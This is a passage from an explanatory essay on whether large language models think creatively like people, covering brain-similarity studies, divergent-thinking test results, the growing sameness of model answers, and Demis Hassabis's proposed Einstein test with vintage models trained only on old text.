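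Compared with the ordinary version, the creativity-trained model was more like the brains of people having more creative ideas, and the reasoning-trained model was less like them. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that training models on problems with one right answer may make them worse at producing many different ideas.

The figures are very uncertain. For the more creative ideas, the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.50 for the creativity-trained model and from −0.36 to 0.17 for the reasoning-trained model. The contrast also depends on the minimum score the researchers set for an answer to count as more creative. The reasoning-trained model's likeness to the more creative ideas falls to −0.49 with a minimum of 2.25, but is 0.03 with a minimum of 1.75. A stricter cut-off might reveal a real effect more clearly, but it leaves only about six answers per person.

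The length of the models' answers may also matter. People answered in a few words, and in this table the versions with shorter answers are more like people having creative ideas. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the version without instruction training also gave short answers but had a likeness of about 0. The researchers also found no link between length and likeness across all their models. Still, answer length is a simpler difference between these versions than how creatively they think. The version trained only to imitate the creativity data had the highest likeness to both groups of ideas.

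The result for reasoning training didn't fully replicate in Qwen, another family of models, where the reasoning-trained version had a positive similarity to the more creative ideas (0.34). A reasoning model also found the unit distance proof, so any loss of similarity to people thinking about kites evidently doesn't prevent mathematical discoveries.

### Creativity test scores

Researchers can also look for a resemblance by giving people and LLMs the same tests. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2026) used the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the words by their average distance in meaning, so "cat, justice, volcano" would score much better than "cat, dog, horse".

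One study compared LLMs with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, and at a high temperature its average score was higher than 72% of people's scores. But the top half of the people had a higher average than any model released up to June 2025. A model can score higher than most people and still score below the top half's average, because that average is higher than about 79% of all scores if scores follow a bell curve.

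The models also used the same words in many of their lists. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists, and "ocean" in over 90% of the lists from GPT-4-turbo, a later version. The most common word in people's lists was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of them. The test scores each list separately, so a model could repeat one good list every time without lowering its score. But GPT-4's scores don't seem to depend on repetition, because raising the temperature reduced the repetition and raised the scores.

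Other comparisons have mixed results. A review by Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, finds that LLMs beat the average person in most comparisons of divergent thinking. But Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite a study of 9,198 people and 215,542 LLM answers in which people did slightly better on the ten-word task. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) reports that leading models matched the average person on a test of chained word associations, but that the best people scored higher.

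It isn't clear how well the ten-word task measures creativity. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, point out that it mainly measures novelty, and that a program picking random dictionary words can produce unrelated words. When they also counted appropriateness, smaller models often scored as the most creative, because advanced models gave more appropriate but less novel answers.

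People did better at creative writing. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that human haikus and film synopses covered a wider range of meanings than GPT-4's, although the people who wrote them were probably skilled writers. The researchers don't assume that people and LLMs get similar scores in similar ways.

### Good answers by "non-creative" means

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, 2025) investigated how the models get their scores. They ran eight experiments comparing Chinese participants with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though not every experiment used all three models. Four experiments tested finished answers, and four tested abilities that psychologists consider part of creative thinking.

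The models did well on most of the finished answers. Human raters found the models' AUT ideas more novel than people's, and GPT-4o's about as appropriate as people's. GPT-4o was 35 percentage points more accurate than people at finding a word that connects three others, such as "cake" for "cream, baking, wedding". People's stories were more novel, but the models' advertisements were more persuasive.

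The models did worse on several of the underlying abilities. When asked for words related to a prompt, they gave words closer to the prompt and to their own earlier words than people did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models reach unusual ideas through small, conventional steps, and that their good results probably come from non-creative means, such as searching and recombining existing ideas.

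The word association result is weak evidence for this. The researchers asked for relevant words, not distant ones, so a model that gave closely related words was following the instructions. In a second task, the researchers asked for a chain of weakly related words, and GPT-4o moved about as far from its earlier words as people did.

The most striking gap was in picture puzzles, where people were 31 percentage points better than GPT-4o at picking the answer from four options. In one puzzle, a man in a shirt marked W points a stick at a man in a shirt marked E, and the answer is "white", from "W hit E". Solving it means seeing the picture as an action, then using the word for that action as part of the answer. When asked to explain their choices, people mostly described reinterpreting the puzzle, while GPT-4o mostly described reasoning from the clues.

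But in an earlier experiment with similar puzzles, GPT-4o was 39 points better than people at producing the answer without any options. It is hard to see how it could do that without being able to reinterpret a picture. The model may have understood the multiple-choice question differently, because that version asked for the option that explained the puzzle "most creatively" and included an option saying that none of the others was adequate. We can't tell from its explanations, since neither people nor models can always say accurately how they reached an answer.

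Zhang and colleagues also tested how people and models judge ideas. People who gave more weight to novelty tended to give less to appropriateness (r = −0.39). GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no such trade-off, which the researchers treat as a difference from human creative thinking. However, GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, showed a stronger trade-off than people did (r = −0.67). When choosing the most creative idea from a list of 12, people did better than GPT-4o but not significantly better than GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

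These experiments show that the models work differently from people in some ways, but they don't show that the models' methods are uncreative, since recombining existing ideas is what Boden calls combinational creativity. The results also may not apply to current models, because none of the three models tested had the kind of reasoning training that later ones received.

### Different models give similar answers

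If LLMs come up with ideas the way people do, a group of LLMs should produce about as much variety as a group of people. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) tested this with 102 people and 22 LLMs. Its main comparison used seven LLMs from different companies. A program measured the distance in meaning between answers, from 0 for identical answers to about 1 for unrelated ones.

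On the AUT, the models' answers were about as original as people's when scored individually. But the average distance between two models' answers was 0.46, compared with 0.74 between two people's. The gap was also large on two other tests, including the ten-word task.

Some of the gap comes from style. LLMs tend to phrase things alike, which makes their answers look more similar than the ideas really are. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, the averages were 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models, which halved the gap. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the original 0.46 to 0.58. (Telling them to be bland and soulless also raised it slightly, to 0.49.)

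A larger study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), gave models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. Answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these percentages are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as high, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of their similarity remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues also found a river in 80.5% of their own models' metaphors about time. Many people would probably say "river" too,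 but neither team asked people for metaphors.

The models may also be getting more alike. Patel and colleagues, a team that includes Wenger, gave the AUT to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the requests used by Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers say they still need to check whether answer length affects the trend. If newer models write longer lists of uses in the same style, their answers could look more alike even if the ideas are no closer.

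### One solution or the same reading?

One explanation for these results is that there may be only a few good ways to represent the world, so brains and machines that get good enough converge on similar ones. Wenger and Kenett mention a hypothesis of this kind, by Huh and colleagues, that large models will inevitably grow more alike. If it also applied to brains, the likeness between larger models and the DMN would suggest that engineering and evolution had led to similar ways of representing the world.

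LLMs may instead resemble people because they learned from what people wrote. People tend to mention bricks and stones in similar contexts, so a model trained on their writing will represent the two as similar, as a brain does. In heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, Wenger similarly says that the models resemble one another because they all train on roughly the same data. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have trained on text written by other models.

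Training on human text explains more of the evidence than convergence does. It explains why a model's activity resembles the brain's before the model produces any ideas, and why the resemblance is about as strong in the non-creative tasks as in the creative ones. Convergence doesn't easily explain the test answers. People's brains all have much the same networks, yet their answers vary far more than the models' do, so a shared way of representing objects doesn't by itself produce shared ideas. The similarity among LLMs probably has more to do with how companies train them. Convergence could still partly explain why larger models are more like the DMN, but larger models also learn more from the text.

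AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence of convergence, though in a much narrower field, because it rediscovered human players' corner sequences without seeing a human game. No LLM has learned without human text, but researchers could instead measure how similar the objects' names are in ordinary writing and remove that effect from the comparison with the brain. If larger models still resembled the DMN more during the AUT, and this pattern was clearly weaker in the control task, the case for convergence would be much stronger.

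Ismayilzada and colleagues hope that comparisons with the brain will help developers evaluate and improve LLMs. That will work only if making a model more like a brain improves its ideas. Their results are correlations, so they can't show whether it does.

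## The Einstein test: can a model form a new concept?

Demis Hassabis's Einstein test is the best-known attempt to say in advance what would count as transformational creativity in a machine. It is meant to require a new concept, which thinking of an unusual use for a brick does not.

### Three grades of creativity

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) reports that Hassabis described three grades of creativity at an MIT panel in 2023: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. The first two terms come from mathematics. If it was 10 degrees at two o'clock and 14 at four, guessing 12 for three o'clock is interpolation and guessing 16 for five o'clock is extrapolation. Invention would be more like coming up with the idea of temperature.

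The writer Raymond Uzwyshyn explains how the grades apply to AI. A system that interpolates stays within its data, one that extrapolates goes beyond familiar patterns but keeps to the rules, and one that invents abandons the rules. AlphaGo's move 37 was an example of extrapolation.

Extrapolation is close to Boden's exploratory creativity, and invention is close to her transformational creativity. But interpolation differs from combinational creativity. A generator trained on a million cat pictures can interpolate a new cat, while combinational creativity joins distant subjects, as in comparing an atom to the solar system. A combination can even be an invention, as when Einstein began general relativity by treating gravity and acceleration as the same thing.

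### Relativity and Go

Hassabis proposed the test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The test is to train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Hassabis said a system that could do this would be an AGI.

A related question, quoted in Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026), is whether an AI could create a game as elegant and beautiful as Go, and not just a new strategy. In January, Hassabis answered "no". This test would be harder to score than the Einstein test, because people might need decades of play to judge a game.

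A program has already invented a decent game, which is much easier than inventing Go. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi evolved the rules of Yavalath, in which you win by getting four in a row but lose if you get three first. Ludi judged candidate games by playing them against itself and measuring qualities such as drama and uncertainty. A publisher later sold Yavalath, and people chose to play it.

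### What Einstein had in 1911

By 1911 Einstein had special relativity, which he published in 1905. It conflicts with Newton's theory of gravity because nothing can travel faster than light in special relativity, while in Newton's theory a mass pulls on distant objects instantly.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) traces how Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle. In 1907 he realised that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. Conversely, a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects move towards the floor exactly as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent within a small region.

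Other results follow from it by deduction. Suppose a lift of height h accelerates upwards at a rate g. Light from the floor takes about h ÷ c to reach the ceiling, where c is the speed of light, and in that time the ceiling gains a speed of g × h ÷ c. Because the ceiling is moving away, the light waves arrive less often, by a fraction

g × h ÷ c²

If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, a clock on the ground floor of a building on Earth must also run slower than one on the roof. For a 100-metre building, the difference is about one second in three million years.

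In 1911, before he had the idea that gravity is curvature, Einstein also predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about twice that, 1.7 arcseconds, because gravity curves space as well as slowing clocks.

Thinking about a spinning disc probably helped him find it. In special relativity, moving rulers shorten along their direction of motion, so more of them fit around the rim of the disc, while rulers laid along its radius keep their length. The circumference then measures more than π times the diameter, which is impossible in Euclidean geometry. Anything on a spinning disc is accelerating, and acceleration is equivalent to gravity, so gravity might change geometry too.

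Einstein got the mathematics of curved spaces from his friend Marcel Grossmann. By 1913 they had nearly the right equations, but Grossmann wrongly concluded that these didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and they gave them up. It took Einstein until November 1915 to find the mistake and reach the final version:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes how space and time curve, and the right side describes the energy, momentum and pressure that curve them.

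| Step | Date | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity is equivalent to acceleration | 1907 | New concept |
| Gravity slows clocks and bends light | 1907–11 | Deduction |
| Gravity is the curvature of space and time | 1912 | New concept, borrowed mathematics |
| The energy of gravity produces more gravity | 1912–13 | Deduction |
| The final equations | 1912–15 | Search and checking |
| Mercury's orbit | 1915 | Deduction |

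These dates are a problem for the test because a model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read about the equivalence principle and would need to make only the second conceptual step. That would still be an extraordinary achievement, but a cutoff of 1906 would test more of what interests Hassabis. The deflection of starlight would be a useful check, because a model that answers about 0.85 arcseconds has got no further than Einstein had in 1911.

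### "LLMs can't jump"

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a position paper on the PhilSci-Archive that LLMs would fail the Einstein test. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of reasoning, which Peirce illustrated with beans. If you know that all the beans in a bag are white, you can deduce that any you take out will be white. If you take out handful after handful of white beans, you can infer by induction that the whole bag is white. If you find white beans on the table next to a bag of white beans, you might guess that they came from the bag. That guess is abduction, a hypothesis that would explain what you found.

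Zahavy's argument is roughly this:

1. Deduction can't supply a theory's axioms, because it starts from them.
2. Induction needs data that the current theory predicts badly. Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had blamed that on an undiscovered planet.
3. So Einstein must have used abduction, and he did it by imagining how falling and accelerating feel.
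4. LLMs have no physical experience to imagine with, so they can't make this jump.

The second step defines error too narrowly. Einstein knew something was wrong because two theories contradicted each other. Zahavy accepts that an AI might notice such a contradiction, much as it might notice a bug in code, but distinguishes noticing it from fixing it. That distinction is fair, but it means the lack of surprising data wasn't the obstacle.

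As for the third step, physical experience can't be what set Einstein apart, because every other physicist in 1907 also knew what falling felt like.

In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) offer as a counterexample Max Planck's 1900 proposal that matter exchanges energy with radiation in packets. They say Planck was responding to classical physics' absurd prediction that a hot object radiates infinite energy, and that he needed no bodily experience to do so.

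Their conclusion is right but their history isn't. The infinity became a famous problem only later. Planck was responding to new infrared measurements that the accepted formula didn't fit. He needed an expression that behaved like 1/U when an oscillator's average energy, U, was small and like 1/U² when it was large, so he tried

1 ÷ (U × (U + b))

where b is a constant for each frequency. This led to a formula that fitted the data, and about two months later he introduced the packets to justify it. The first step towards quantum theory was an interpolation, which Hassabis puts in the lowest grade.

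Balani and Panda also report a reply by Farmer, who suggests that some abduction means recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same. The equivalence principle may be an example, because it equates the mass that resists acceleration with the mass that gravity acts on. LLMs are fairly good at finding such matches.

### The record of 2026

Since Zahavy published in January, an OpenAI model has guessed that number fields of growing degree would refute Erdős's conjecture, then proved that they do. That looks a lot like forming a hypothesis and testing it. Zahavy could reply that his argument about physical experience concerns physics, and that mathematics may need a different kind of simulation. He also concedes, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, that LLMs can pick the most likely of several known explanations,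 as a doctor does. But he denies that they can invent a cause that no one has described yet.

In physics, AI has mostly solved problems that people set. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, and that when its answers differed from the experts', the experts were sometimes wrong. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new approach to quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. The approach covers only gravity without matter. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes mixed reactions, including one physicist who called it a "publicity stunt". The model helped with calculations and proofs, according to РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6*, so its role was closer to Grossmann's than to Einstein's.

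Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They find AI examples of the first two and none of the third. They attribute this gap to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth years of work, rather than to a lack of creativity, since new ideas are easy to generate when so many are possible. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from.

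*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches this problem mathematically. It uses the Good–Turing estimate, which says that the probability of meeting something you have never seen is about

number of things seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

If 50 of your 1,000 observations were of facts that turned up only once, the next observation has about a 5% chance of being a fact you haven't seen. A model that allows for this will sometimes state things that weren't in its training data. Some of these could be discoveries and many will be false, and according to the paper, no clean boundary separates the two. So a model can produce new hypotheses without a special faculty for conceptual leaps, but it needs a good critic to assess them.

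Zahavy's claim that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of the jump is therefore much stronger than the evidence supports. LLMs haven't yet produced a new framework for physics, but very few physicists have either.

### Models that have read only old books

Several teams have trained what they call vintage models, on text from before a certain date:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training tokens |
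|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-1900 | about 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

The most direct attempt at rediscovery is Michael Hla's GPT-1900, part of the Machina Mirabilis project. Hla trained the model on old text and then on physics texts. He then used reinforcement learning on observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the task as reasoning through why the old physics fails. That version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher.

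This is much easier than what Einstein or Planck did. Hla chose the observations and told the model they were a problem, which is a large hint. Explaining why a theory fails also falls far short of replacing it.

Some versions may also have seen answers in their training data. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model behind the physics versions trained on physics texts from before 1905. Planck published his idea of energy packets in 1900, so those texts could have included it. Hla also built a stricter series, and *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard starting model had included some later data.

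Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) mention Hassabis's question in *Introducing talkie* but report a different test. They showed vintage models a few short Python programs and asked them to write new ones, although nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. The models solved a few very simple problems. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a small but real generalization to a subject that didn't exist when talkie's training text was written.

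### Too little text, and too much of it modern

A vintage model could fail just because it isn't very capable. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had. Old text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%. They think they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which nobody would have expected to derive general relativity. They have also used mainly English text so far, and Einstein published in German.

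It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model's training text. Despite filtering, talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, perhaps because its training text included modern introductions and footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. This can detect leaked knowledge of a war, but it could miss a single sentence about curved space in a modern preface to an old physics book, and that sentence could spoil the Einstein test.

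Later training can also leak knowledge into a model. Levine and colleagues used one modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. A judge whose training data included general relativity could reward a model for drifting towards the theory.

Researchers could instead test a modern model and disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues remove technical terms from landmark results and ask models to work them out again. But relativity is hard to disguise, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows. In that study, a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two accounts reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48%, no better than guessing, when the researchers renamed everything. On relativity, it scored 100% both times because the expression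 1 ÷ √(1 − v²) still identified the theory.

Lost memory explains only part of the drop for the other cases. Two of the five cases were artificial controls, and the model's score still fell from 83% to 25% on those. Removing names can make a problem harder even for a model that has never seen it, because names carry meaning.

### One right answer, and one person who found it

The test also accepts only the theory that physicists eventually adopted. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published another theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity. It got Mercury's orbit wrong, but many astronomers thought something else was disturbing Mercury. A model that came up with Nordström's theory would fail the test, even though it had formed a new theory from the knowledge of the time.

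Elon Musk objects that the test sets the bar at superintelligence, since Einstein was an exception among humans (reported in NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Hassabis's definition of AGI answers this objection. In an interview published by CMSWire, he defines it as having all the cognitive abilities humans can have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. The definition is consistent, but although a clean pass would be overwhelming evidence of creativity, a failure would reveal little because nearly every human would fail too.

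Shalyt and colleagues suggest adding artificial worlds with hidden laws, where a model would have to invent a simple theory. Nobody could have written about these worlds beforehand, so the answers could not leak into the model's training data. Researchers could also make the worlds easy enough for ordinary physicists to solve, which would show whether a model does worse than those physicists or only worse than Einstein.

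### What to try after a failure

Zahavy proposes a world model as the remedy. This is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, ideally in response to actions. A video generator can show an apple falling, but Zahavy wants a system that can also act in the scene, for example by cutting the lift's cable. DeepMind's Genie, which generates environments that a user can act in, is a step towards this. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that Hassabis also thinks AI needs to understand the physical world. A world model could let a machine run Einstein's thought experiment, but the machine would still have to come up with the idea of running it.

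Continual learning might help more. Einstein spent eight years on general relativity, building on his earlier failures, whereas Hassabis says today's AI has a "goldfish brain" (heise online, *Google DeepMind CEO*). In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he lists continual learning, better memory and long-term planning as likely gaps. He isn't sure whether more scale will fill them, but leans towards thinking one or two big new ideas are needed.

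Hassabis mentions the brain there too, as an example of a system that stores only what is important. Engineers can use this hint by trying different rules for what to keep, without finding out which rule the brain uses. Shalyt and colleagues' other suggestions, which have little to do with neuroscience, are to train models to propose questions and stick with unpopular ideas for longer, and to give them algebra software for testing candidate theories.

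A model could fail the Einstein test because it lacks enough text, computing power or memory, a world model, or good judgement. Engineers can work on all of these without a theory of how brains produce ideas. Deutsch would say it failed because we lack a philosophical theory, which isn't neuroscience either. To support the brain-first route, someone would have to show that the other remedies don't work and that an idea from brain research does.

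If a model fails, researchers could give it hints to help narrow down the cause, starting with the equivalence principle, then adding the spinning disc, and then Grossmann's mathematics. If it needs only the first hint to succeed, it has trouble forming that concept. If it still fails with all three, it may simply be bad at physics.
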